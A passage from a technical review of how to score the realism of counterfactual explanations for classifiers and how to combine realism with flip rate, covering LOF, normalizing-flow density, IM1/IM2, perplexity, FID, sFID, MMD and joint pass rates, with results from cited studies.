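**Nearest-neighbour distance** is the simplest score. It averages the distance from the explanation to its $k$ closest real examples $x^{[1]},\dots,x^{[k]}$, with weights $w_i$ that sum to one:

$$s_{\text{NN}}(x')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,d(x',x^{[i]}).$$

A shorter distance from an explanation to its $k$ nearest real examples counts as a better score. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *COUNTARFACTUALS* that with $k=1$, an explanation in a nearly empty gap between two dense regions can score well if one stray example lies nearby. They measured the effect on synthetic tables where they knew the true likelihood of every row. The median rank correlation with that likelihood was 0.69 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.84 for a density estimated with random forests.

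The score also fails if the reference set contains the original input. An adversarial change alters an image very little, so the altered image's nearest neighbour is the original and the distance is tiny. Restricting the reference set to the target class avoids this. Pixel-by-pixel distance causes another problem for images, because a digit shifted sideways by a few pixels can be far from an otherwise identical one.

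**The local outlier factor (LOF)** compares how crowded the explanation's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Let $d_k(b)$ be the distance from a real example $b$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(a)$ the $k$ nearest neighbours of $a$. The local density of $a$ is

$$\rho_k(a)=\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b\in N_k(a)}\max\{d_k(b),\,d(a,b)\}\Big]^{-1},$$

and the factor is the neighbours' average density divided by the explanation's own:

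$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b\in N_k(x')}\frac{\rho_k(b)}{\rho_k(x')}.$$

A value near 1 is normal, and a value of 3 means the neighbours are about three times as densely packed as the explanation. Because the comparison is local, an explanation in the middle of a small cluster of faulty records can still score 1.

The factor is also unreliable when the data contain repeated rows. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, compared six methods on seven tabular datasets. On two of these, Audit and Heloc, most methods had LOF values between $10^6$ and $10^9$. Isolation Forest, which scores examples by how easily random splits separate them from the rest, rated the counterfactuals from most of these methods as normal on average. The paper says only that almost all methods struggle with LOF on these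 two datasets. Duplicates are a likely cause. If a row has more than $k$ identical copies, the distances among them are zero and their density is infinite, which software typically turns into a very large number.

Papers differ on whether a higher LOF score is better. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) computes LOF within the target class and reports it so that higher is better. Its values range from −0.98 to 1.00, which suggests that each is an average of scores of +1 for normal points and −1 for outliers.

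**Density under a normalizing flow** comes closest to the formal requirement. A flow is a chain of invertible functions $f_1,\dots,f_K$ that turns a simple random variable $z$, usually Gaussian, into data. To score an explanation, one runs the chain backwards to find its $z$, then corrects the density of $z$ for the stretching at each step:

$$\log p(x'\mid y^{+})=\log p(z)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|.$$

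A step that doubles lengths in one direction halves the density, because it spreads the same probability over twice the space. A higher density indicates a closer resemblance to real data, but only up to a point. A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, yet almost all samples from it lie about 32 standard deviations away. An explanation can therefore have a higher density than any real example and still be atypical.

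Wielopolski and colleagues set their threshold at the median density of the training data, so about half of the real training examples fail it. With a logistic regression classifier, at least 99% of the counterfactuals from their method, PPCEF, passed on each dataset. PPCEF's outputs are thus more typical than real data, but that does not make them equally realistic.

With images, the density is often computed for a compressed code instead of the picture, and a code can be probable under the flow but still decode into a poor image. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, scored three methods this way on photographs of faces. The older method REVISE had the best log density, at −1,909, compared with −1,951 for their own method and −2,210 for a third, CLARITY. But REVISE had the worst FID (lower is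 better), at 443, compared with 124 and 105 for the other two.

**Autoencoder reconstruction** relies on an autoencoder rebuilding inputs that resemble its training data more accurately than those that don't. The basic score is the error $\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2$. Van Looveren and Klaise show the weakness of this score with a handwritten five that a search had turned into a supposed "three". An autoencoder trained on all ten digits rebuilt the image as a clear five, so the error was no evidence that the image resembled a three.

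They proposed two scores that use an autoencoder $\mathrm{AE}_{y^{+}}$ trained only on the target class and, for the first score, another, $\mathrm{AE}_{y}$, trained only on the original class:

$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}_{y^{+}}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}_{y}(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon},\qquad \mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{AE}_{y^{+}}(x')-\mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}.$$

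Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values of IM1 and IM2 are better. IM1 falls below 1 when the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the explanation better than the original-class autoencoder does. The false three had an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15, while a more convincing counterfactual, a six, had an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12.

Because IM1 is a ratio, an image that both autoencoders reconstruct equally badly also scores about 1. IM2 has a different weakness, which is that it compares two reconstructions with each other, not with the explanation. It also divides by total brightness, so adding bright pixels can lower the score.

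Tests of the two scores, IM1 and IM2, conflict. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) tested them on real images instead of counterfactuals. Digits of the target class from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, served as ideal explanations, and random images from a related collection, EMNIST, as bad ones. IM1 separated the two groups at the 5% significance level, but IM2 did not, even though the ideal images came from the autoencoders' training data. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) found the reverse in two examples, where IM1 gave much better scores to the less realistic counterfactuals and IM2 did not. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers judged realism by eye and preferred the output of their own method.

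**Perplexity** is the usual score for text. A language model reads the explanation and assigns each of its $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) a probability $p_i$ given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x')=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n)^{-1/n}.$$

A perplexity of 30 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, used GPT-2 to score news articles that other language models had rewritten to change a topic classifier's decision. For articles rewritten by one of these models, mean perplexity ranged from 37.5 to 208.6, depending on the rewriting method.

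Perplexity averages over tokens, so one absurd word raises it less in a long text than in a short one. Suppose every token has a probability of 1 in 30 except for one word at 1 in a million. That word raises the perplexity from 30 to about 32 in a 200-token review, but to 85 in a ten-token sentence. Repetitive text can have very low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict. Perplexity also measures fluency relative to the language model's training text, not resemblance to the target class, so a fluent recipe would pass as a film review unless the tester also compared it with real reviews.

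### Scores for a whole set

As Vaeth and colleagues point out, FID is unsuitable for judging an individual explanation. It compares means and covariances, and a single image has no covariance. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) sets out the calculation:

1. Pass the real and the generated images through InceptionV3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and record its internal features for each image.
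2. For each set, compute the mean of every feature ($\mu_r$ for real images, $\mu_g$ for generated ones) and the covariance matrix of the features ($\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$).
3. Combine them:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, the FID formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. If the means are 3 and 5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the result is 4 + 1 = 5. FID doesn't change if the sets differ only in ways that leave the means and covariances of their features the same. The features come from a network trained on everyday photographs, so they may miss details that matter in X-rays.

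The usual evaluation of counterfactuals computes FID against the original images, which makes the score too favorable. A useless generator that returned every image unchanged would have an FID of zero, better than a separate batch of real photographs, which would always differ somewhat from the originals and score above zero. Counterfactuals that change only a few pixels around the mouth get most of the same advantage.

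Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) introduced split FID (sFID) in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* to remove this advantage. They divide the images into two sets, generate counterfactuals for one, and compute the FID between those counterfactuals and the originals in the other. They do this ten times and average the results. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a variant that splits the images once, computes the FID in both directions, and averages the two values. FID tends to rise as the number of images falls, so sFID values from different studies are comparable only if the procedure and sample size match.

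The correction can change a comparison considerably. The table shows some results from Jeanneret and colleagues, who proposed ACE. The traffic task is to decide whether a car should go forward or slow down. Lower is better in both columns.

| Task | Images | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic scenes (BDD-OIA) | DiME | 13.70 | 26.06 |
| | ACE, first distance setting | 2.09 | 22.13 |
| Age, high-resolution faces | DiME | 18.7 | 27.8 |
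| | ACE, second distance setting | 16.4 | 28.2 |
| Age, smaller faces | ACE before refinement | 3.93 | 6.71 |
| | ACE after diffusion filtering only | 4.23 | 6.20 |

On the traffic scenes, DiME's FID is more than six times ACE's, but its sFID is only 18% higher. Most of ACE's apparent lead therefore came from leaving more pixels unchanged. The order reverses in the other two comparisons. Jeanneret and colleagues found visible artefacts in ACE's unrefined images, but those images still had better FID scores than the filtered ones.

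sFID removes only the comparison of each counterfactual with its own original. A photograph with an imperceptible adversarial change is still almost entirely a real photograph, so it will score about as well as an untouched one. Nor does sFID test resemblance to the target class unless the reference half contains only real images of that class.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares two sets through the similarities between their members. The tester first chooses a similarity function, or kernel, such as $k(a,b)=\exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 for distant ones. The next step is to average the similarity over pairs of real examples $x,\tilde{x}$, pairs of generated ones $g,\tilde{g}$, and mixed pairs:

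$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,\tilde{x})]+\mathbb{E}[k(g,\tilde{g})]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,g)].$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 among real items, 0.8 among generated items and 0.5 between the two sets, the squared discrepancy is 0.6 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. When both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. In this example, the generated items also resemble one another more than the real ones do (0.8 against 0.6), which is a sign of too little variety. To judge whether a result is larger than chance would produce, the tester can pool the real and generated items and repeatedly split them at random, recomputing the score each time.

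Unlike FID, MMD needs no image network and can compare table rows or, with a suitable kernel, graphs. With a Gaussian kernel and enough data, it can detect any difference between two distributions. In practice, the score loses its power to separate the sets if the kernel width $\sigma$ is very small, because all distinct items then count as completely different, or very large, because they all count as alike. The reference set should exclude the originals here too.

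Van Looveren and Klaise used a test based on MMD to compare six versions of their search on handwritten digits. The test often rejected the two versions that had no term pulling the image towards typical members of the target class. One of these penalised autoencoder error, so being easy to reconstruct was not enough to make the counterfactuals resemble their target class.

### Scores that are not independent

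Every learned realism score has errors, and some unrealistic inputs score too well. A generator that searches for inputs with a good score will tend to find those unrealistic ones. Checking the result with the same score repeats the error, so the check can confirm that the search worked but adds no evidence that the result resembles real data.

PPCEF's near-perfect pass rate is an example, because its search maximises density under the flow up to the threshold, and the pass rate is then measured with the same flow. On a dataset of handwritten digits, all of PPCEF's counterfactuals passed, compared with only 18% of those from CBCE, which reuses feature values from real cases. But CBCE scored slightly better on the same data by LOF (1.02 against 1.12) and Isolation Forest (0.04 against 0.03), neither of which PPCEF optimises. PPCEF did better on other data, with an LOF between 1.01 and 1.03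 on four of the seven datasets. These scores are far better evidence of its realism than the pass rate.

Vaeth and colleagues report bits per dimension, which have the same limitation because the diffusion model that produced their images also supplies the likelihood. *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder for Visual Counterfactuals* (2021) avoids the problem by using FID to compare 2,048 counterfactuals and reconstructions with 2,048 other test images. It uses FID because its method artificially lowers a divergence that would otherwise indicate realism.

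The explained classifier's own features are no better for judging resemblance to real data. An adversarial change moves those features towards the target class, so the altered image can lie among real members of the class in feature space while looking nothing like them. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test from 2021, in which Kenny and Keane checked for unrealistic images by switching off parts of the explained network at random. A network that is confidently wrong about an image may stay confident during this test. InceptionV3 provides a more independent check, unless the explained classifier is itself an Inception network or shares its training data. In the text experiments of Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 scored the rewrites but was not used to produce them.

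### Five methods and every target class

Kareem and colleagues tested how closely realism scores agree. They ran five counterfactual methods on nine networks, six trained on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they took 100 images and tried every possible target class.

The simplest method, alibi-CF, follows the 2017 formulation and changes pixels without a generative model. Min-Edit and C-Min-Edit search the codes of a GAN, and C-Min-Edit also penalises distance from the original. PIECE uses the same GAN but focuses on features of the original that would be unusual in the target class. The fifth method, Van Looveren and Klaise's alibi-Proto-CF, uses an autoencoder and pulls the image's code towards the average code of nearby target-class examples.

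The study used IM1, IM2 and a score called implausibility. Altmeyer and colleagues defined implausibility as the average distance from the explanation to a sample of real target-class examples, so lower is better. For images, Kareem and colleagues replaced the distance with structural similarity, which rises as two pictures become more alike, so in their results higher implausibility is better, despite the name.

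They also added Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures how closely neighbouring locations resemble each other. For an image with $n$ pixels of brightness $x_i$ and mean brightness $\bar{x}$,

$$I=\frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixel $j$ is one of the eight pixels surrounding pixel $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all weights. Large smooth areas give a value near 1, and random static gives a value near 0. A fine checkerboard also gives a value near 0, because each pixel's four diagonal neighbours match it and the other four have the opposite value, so their contributions cancel.

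Kareem and colleagues treat higher values of Moran's I as better. In their example, four of the methods turned a seven with a value of 0.723 into a "three". Three of the results scored between 0.685 and 0.728, while the alibi-Proto-CF result, which had a checkerboard pattern in one corner, scored 0.451. Moran's I is useful for catching this kind of noise, but it doesn't compare the image with real data, and a smooth grey smudge would score very well. The study also tried the absolute difference between the values for the original and the counterfactual, with lower as better. A method can do well on this measure by changing the image very little. On MNIST, the best score went to alibi-CF, which had also made the smallest changes.

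The table gives averages over the networks. "All targets" is the percentage of image–target pairs for which the method succeeded, and "any target" is the percentage of images for which it reached at least one target. The realism scores cover only successful counterfactuals.

| Data | Method | All targets | Any target | IM1 (lower is better) | IM2 (lower is better) | Implausibility (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
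|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C-Min-Edit | 68.65 | 98.82 | 3.31 | 0.109 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| | Min-Edit | 61.69 | 97.64 | 3.46 | 0.108 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| | PIECE | 27.22 | 78.79 | 3.03 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| | alibi-CF | 60.55 | 76.60 | 1.60 | 0.111 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| | alibi-Proto-CF | 67.21 | 100.00 | 1.08 | 0.253 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | C-Min-Edit | 99.30 | 100.00 | 1.05 | 0.0017 | 0.010 | 0.86 |
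| | Min-Edit | 98.48 | 100.00 | 1.05 | 0.0017 | 0.010 | 0.86 |
| | PIECE | 75.48 | 99.00 | 1.04 | 0.0016 | 0.011 | 0.87 |
| | alibi-CF | 91.74 | 100.00 | 1.08 | 0.0008 | −0.006 | 0.82 |
| | alibi-Proto-CF | 65.78 | 100.00 | 1.02 | 0.0040 | −0.007 | 0.50 |

PIECE succeeded for 27.22% of the MNIST image–target pairs but reached at least one target for 78.79% of the images. A benchmark that counted an image as a success if any target was reached would make PIECE look almost three times as reliable. PIECE's success rate ranged from 9% for turning a seven into a six to 57% for turning a four into a nine. Some failures were unrelated to the classes and occurred because searches ran out of time or got stuck, or because the original code contained bugs. On one network that the team had converted between software libraries, alibi-CF failed for almost every image, which lowered its MNIST average.

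The target class also affects the comparison of realism. PIECE's scores on MNIST cover only the roughly one quarter of pairs that it could solve, which may be the easier ones. A fair comparison would use only the pairs that all methods solved.

The realism scores are least consistent for alibi-Proto-CF, which has the best IM1 on both datasets but the worst IM2, implausibility and Moran's I. Its search includes an autoencoder loss, and IM1 also relies on autoencoders, so both probably fail to detect some of the same flaws. IM1 uses class-specific autoencoders that are separate from the one in the search, which suggests that training a new model of the same kind does not make a metric fully independent of the search. *DA-DGCEx* shows the same pattern in its examples, where this method produced unrealistic images despite a low IM1.

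Across individual counterfactuals, the rank correlation between IM1 and implausibility was 0.014 on MNIST and −0.066 on CIFAR-10. Perfect agreement would give −1, because lower is better for one measure and higher is better for the other. Both correlations are statistically significant, but only because the samples are large (22,877 and 12,353). The correlation between Moran's I and implausibility, where perfect agreement would give +1, was 0.262 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. Kareem and colleagues attribute this agreement mainly to alibi-Proto-CF, whose images form a separate cluster that scores badly on both measures.

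These correlations show that the scores are not interchangeable, but they don't show which score is right. IM1 averages on MNIST are unreliable because the standard deviations for the three GAN-based methods are around 10, and a few extreme ratios can dominate the mean. On CIFAR-10, IM1 is close to 1 for every method and hardly distinguishes them. The study describes realism as considerably lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but this is true only of implausibility, since IM1, IM2 and Moran's I are mostly better on CIFAR-10. Two genuine photographs of different ships may share very little pixel structure, so an implausibility of 0.01 could be normal for real images. Scoring held-out photographs the same way would show whether it is.

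### Choosing at least two measures

A check of resemblance to real data should use at least two measures, chosen so that each rejects fakes that the others accept. A low correlation between the measures is not enough, because a measure that returned random numbers would correlate weakly with everything. None of them should use the generator, the explained classifier or a score that the search optimised.

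The tester can check a proposed pair of measures on examples known to be real or fake. Held-out real examples of the target class should pass both measures. Every kind of fake should fail at least one. These fakes include random noise, heavily blurred examples, and real inputs from the original class with an adversarial change. If some kind of fake passes both, the tester needs to add another measure.

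For images, IM1 and Moran's I complement each other. Static can have an acceptable IM1 of about 1, but its Moran's I is near 0. If an imperceptible change to a nine makes the classifier label it a seven, Moran's I stays normal, but the autoencoder trained on sevens should reconstruct the image poorly, which raises IM1. Blurred images may pass both checks, so a large set also needs sFID or MMD against real images of the target class. For tables, LOF works well for measuring density within the target class once duplicate rows are removed. For text, perplexity can catch broken sentences, and distance to the nearest real texts of the target class can catch fluent sentences on the wrong subject.

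## Combining the two checks into one verdict

Papers usually report the flip rate and a realism score separately, each averaged over the whole test set. Anyone who relies on an explanation needs it to both flip the classifier's prediction and be realistic, and the separate averages do not show how often the same explanation does both.

### What two averages leave open

Suppose 90% of a method's explanations pass the check for classifier agreement and 90% pass the check for data realism, so 10% fail each. If the same explanations fail both checks, 90% pass both. If no explanation fails both, 20% fail one or the other, and only 80% pass both. When the two rates are 50%, the joint figure can be anything from 0% to 50%. A generator would reach 0% by returning half of its inputs unedited, which look real but change nothing, and turning the other half into static that flips the classifier. In general,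 if a share $a$ passes the agreement check and a share $r$ passes the realism check, the share $J$ that passes both satisfies

$$\max(0,\,a+r-1)\;\le\;J\;\le\;\min(a,\,r).$$

In the 90% example, multiplying the two pass rates gives a joint rate of 81%, but this is correct only if the checks are independent. A lightly edited image tends to look real but keep its class, while a heavily edited one tends to change class but look unrealistic, which pushes the joint rate below the product. If the search breaks down on hard inputs, its outputs for those inputs fail both checks, which pushes the joint rate above the product.

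The bounds can show whether a published table supports a ranking. Oueslati and colleagues compared their generator C-VCE, a diffusion model that has a built-in layer of named concepts such as "smiling", with an older diffusion method, L-DVCE, on editing celebrity faces. The last column below is calculated from the bounds. The calculation treats an image as realistic if an off-the-shelf face detector still finds a face in it, and assumes that both rates cover the same images.

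| Generator | Flip rate | No face found | sFID (lower is better) | Possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-DVCE | 99.84% | 3.84% | 11.65 | 96.0–96.2% |
| C-VCE | 97.88% | 2.44% | 11.42 | 95.4–97.6% |

L-DVCE flips the classifier's prediction slightly more often but also ruins more images. The ranges of possible joint rates overlap, so either generator could have the higher rate. The face detector is also a lenient test of realism. The paper describes glowing teeth and plastic-looking skin in L-DVCE's images, and a detector could easily find a face despite both.

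Another problem with the flip rates is that the paper says "an external classifier" counted the flips, without naming that classifier or saying that it is the one being explained. C-VCE changes an image by switching concepts in its own concept layer, and uses a classifier's gradients only to decide which regions to edit. If the classifier that counted the flips is just a smile detector chosen for convenience, 97.88% measures how often C-VCE succeeds in adding smiles to photographs, not how well it agrees with the classifier being explained.

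### Requiring both thresholds

The most direct rule tests each explanation twice and counts those that pass both tests. With $N$ attempts, the joint pass rate is

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{y^{+}}(x'_i)\ge\tau\big]\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[q(x'_i)\ge\alpha\big],$$

where $q$ is the share of held-out real examples that score no better than the explanation, and $\alpha$ is the lowest acceptable share. As with the flip rate, failed searches count as attempts. If the tester uses two realism measures, the explanation has to pass both.

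In the following invented example, two methods each make one explanation for the same 1,000 inputs.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both checks | 760 | 800 |
| Pass agreement only | 140 | 40 |
| Pass realism only | 90 | 20 |
| Pass neither | 10 | 140 |
| Agreement rate | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Realism rate | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| Product of the two rates | 76.5% | 68.9% |
| Joint pass rate | 76.0% | 80.0% |

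Method A has higher agreement and realism rates, and so a higher product of the two, but Method B produces 40 more usable explanations, those that pass both checks. This is because most of B's failures are on 140 inputs where its explanations fail both checks, while 230 of A's explanations pass one check and fail the other.

The joint pass rate doesn't measure how close a failed explanation came to passing. With $\tau=0.9$, a target probability of 0.89 counts the same as 0.01. Reporting all four counts recovers some of this information and helps identify what to fix. A's 140 unrealistic flips point to adversarial changes, and its 90 realistic failures suggest edits that are too small. The rate also doesn't measure variety, so it should be reported with a set-level score such as MMD. With that addition, the joint pass rate is the best main figure for comparing methods or deciding whether to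 use one at all.

Some methods include both requirements in their definition of a counterfactual. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the closest input that the classifier assigns to the target class and whose density under that class exceeds a threshold. The paper approximates this by training a generator on a weighted sum of two losses. This doesn't guarantee either condition, so the tester still has to apply both thresholds to the output.

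Requiring both checks also helps only if the realism check can reject an adversarial change. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* that common measures gave tiny adversarial-like changes better scores than good counterfactuals, so they recommended combining several measures.

### Filtering on agreement, then ranking by realism

Another common rule is to discard every explanation that failed to flip the classifier and rank the rest by realism. This works well for choosing one explanation to show to a person. For example, if the generator makes ten candidates for one input, the tester picks the most realistic of those that reach the target class. That candidate may still be unrealistic if all ten were, so it also has to pass the realism threshold on a measure not used in the ranking.

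The same rule can mislead when used to compare methods, because each method's average then covers different inputs. Some inputs lie close to the decision boundary and need only a small, harmless change. A method that succeeds only on those inputs will have an excellent average for realism. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 tabular datasets, compared two methods that find one change for a whole subgroup of people. T-CREx produced closer and more realistic counterfactuals than GLANCE, but its success rates were very low, so its advantage may come from which cases it solved.

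Including the failures creates the opposite bias, since an unedited input looks real. On the task of changing a face's apparent age, Qiao and colleagues report an FID of 9.7 for ACE and 17.8 for DiME, where lower is better. But ACE changed the classifier's prediction for only 63.45% of the faces, compared with 94.55% for DiME, so at most 63.45% of ACE's attempts can pass both checks. ACE also has a worse sFID than DiME, at 33.95 compared with 26.54.

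When Oueslati and colleagues asked for beards on women, a rare combination in the training photographs, C-VCE flipped the classifier's prediction for 1.27% of the images and L-DVCE for 74.83%. They treat C-VCE's result as a strength because it avoids the pasted-on beards that L-DVCE produced. But almost all of C-VCE's images fail as explanations, and a realism average that included them would count them as successes.

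In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) described both biases. They trained a generator using only a classifier's predictions and compared it with other methods. One of these was LORE, which derives counterfactuals from a simple local imitation of the classifier. They measured realism by conditional MMD, the discrepancy between the counterfactuals for a target class and the training examples the classifier assigns to that class. They included failed counterfactuals in this score. The figures below are averages over five classifiers and three random seeds, and lower MMD is better.

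| Data | Method | Reached the target | Squared MMD, class 0 | Squared MMD, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | LORE | 18.1% | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| | New method | 98.6% | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Breast Cancer | LORE | 26.0% | 0.109 | 0.080 |
| | New method | 99.2% | 0.036 | 0.097 |

On the Adult data, LORE has the better MMD for both classes even though more than four-fifths of its attempts failed. The paper's explanation is that the two income groups overlap, so a person whom the classifier still places in the original group can resemble many people in the target group. On Breast Cancer, where the classes are further apart, failed attempts should stand out and raise the MMD. This happens for class 0, but for class 1 LORE again scores slightly better, although the standard deviations there are 0.035 and 0.050. Samoilescu and colleagues conclude that conditional MMD should never be read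 without the success rate and the size of the changes.

Comparing the methods only on inputs that all of them solved means they are judged on the same inputs, but some bias remains. Samoilescu and colleagues point out that, when the measure is the size of the change, this restriction can favour a method that only ever alters one feature and usually fails. The restriction also excludes the inputs on which the methods differ most.

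A better remedy is to multiply the success rate by the pass rate among the successes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) did this in *Robust to Which Model Change?* for a different second check, whether a counterfactual still works after someone retrains or replaces the classifier. On a wine dataset, 93.1% of the valid counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME survived such changes, which put it close to one of the strongest methods. But only 72.8% of its outputs were valid, so its combined rate was 0.728 × 0.931, or 67.8%. That was lower than the combined rate of a baseline that returns a nearby real example.

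This multiplication is exact, unlike the product of two overall averages, because the 93.1% covers only outputs that passed the first check. The same holds for realism: in the invented example, 84% of Method B's explanations flip the classifier and 95.2% of those flips are realistic, so 80% of its explanations pass both checks. Papers that filter on agreement could therefore report a joint pass rate without extra work, provided they report the share of flips above a realism threshold and not just the mean score.

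### Multiplying the scores

A tester who wants a finer scale than pass or fail can multiply each explanation's agreement score by its realism score, or take the geometric mean, which is the square root of that product. *GIN-Graph* scores its generated graphs this way. If either score is zero, the combined score is zero. Otherwise, improving either score raises the combined score.

The order of averaging and multiplying scores matters a great deal. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) showed this in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* with programs that rewrite sentences in another style. They scored each output on whether a classifier recognised the new style, whether it kept the original meaning and whether it was fluent. To test the scoring, they built a system that copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style.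 The copies kept their meaning and the random sentences had the right style, so each average looked tolerable even though the system never rewrote anything.

In converting sentences between formal and informal English, the trap's three averages had a geometric mean of 58.9, ahead of two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5. When the researchers instead multiplied the three scores for each sentence before averaging, the trap dropped to 7.3, while the published systems scored 20.0 and 18.6. Of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed, only three had combined the scores sentence by sentence and reported absolute performance. An explanation generator could score well on separate averages in the same way, by mixing untouched originals with adversarial images.

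Even a product calculated for each explanation has weaknesses. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same product as 0.6 and 0.6, so a high classifier score can make up for a low realism score. The ranking also depends on the arbitrary choice of scale, since squaring one of the scores can change which explanation comes first. When $q$ is the realism score, the product ranks an ordinary real photograph, with a $q$ of about 0.5, below an unusually typical one with a $q$ of 0.95. Replacing $q$ with $\min(1,\,q/\alpha)$ avoids this by giving a score of 1 to everything above the threshold $\alpha$.

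The product of the two scores is most useful for checking whether a small change has helped during a generator's search, and for ranking explanations that have already passed both checks. The mean product is a poor main result to report because readers cannot work out from a mean of 0.6 how many explanations are usable.

### Curves over editing strength

Most generators have a setting that controls how strongly they edit. Raising it usually flips the classifier's prediction more often but makes the images less realistic, so the result of a comparison at one setting can depend on which setting is used. A trade-off curve plots flip rate against realism as the setting varies. A method is clearly better if its curve is ahead over the whole range. If two curves cross, the choice depends on how much editing the user will accept.

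Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, used such curves to compare explanations of deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that separate manipulated faces from real ones. Their generator turns a fake face into noise and back, and the detector's gradients push the face towards "real" on the way back. A heatmap confines most of the editing to the regions that the detector relies on. For each dataset, they sampled 400 manipulated images and kept those that the detector had classified correctly. They then varied each method's editing strength and plotted COUT against FID. COUT is high when the most heavily edited pixels flip the classifier's decision early.

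Their own method had the best curve across the plotted range, although DISC, the method of Thiagarajan and colleagues, came close at low FID with one detector and dataset. The study also reports the point on each curve with the highest COUT at an FID between 10 and 30. The table gives these points for the FaceForensics++ dataset.

| Detector | Method | Flip rate | COUT | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
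| EfficientNet | DISC | 100.0% | 0.189 | 14.34 |
| | ACE | 55.0% | −0.095 | 27.96 |
| | Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 0.437 | 18.73 |
| | Counter-DECEIVR | 99.8% | 0.815 | 18.65 |
| Swin-v2 | ACE | 50.0% | −0.089 | 18.81 |
| | Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 95.5% | 0.729 | 19.37 |
| | Counter-DECEIVR | 95.0% | 0.754 | 20.75 |

With EfficientNet, Counter-DECEIVR leads the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model on all three measures. With Swin-v2, its COUT is only slightly higher and its flip rate and FID are slightly worse, so these two points alone would not show which method is better. DiME does not appear because its FID did not fall below 50 at any strength.

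However, the FID in this study compares the counterfactuals with the fake images they started from, so leaving those images unedited improves the score, and the score does not measure data realism. At the setting where the generator only reconstructs its input, the flip rate was 0%. Ntrougkas and colleagues acknowledge that the best values lie somewhere in the middle, yet they count a lower FID at equal COUT as better. The curves therefore show how efficiently each method changes the detector's decision for a given departure from the original image. A test of realism would have to compare the counterfactuals with held-out photographs of real faces, since "real" is the target class.

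Strong editing can also flip the detector's decision for reasons unrelated to the evidence the detector uses. At the highest strengths, the generator largely redraws the masked region, and in one series a pair of glasses vanished. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute such changes to what the generator has learned about faces, not to the detector. When they removed the heatmap, the decision flipped for every image, but COUT fell from 0.815 to 0.617 and FID rose from 18.65 to 21.25.

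A curve can also show a weakness that isn't visible at a single setting. Oueslati and colleagues tried five strengths for each generator and chose one for the main comparison. At that setting, L-DVCE's sFID of 11.65 was almost equal to C-VCE's. When they pushed L-DVCE towards a flip rate of 100%, its sFID rose above 24, while C-VCE's stayed low at maximum strength.

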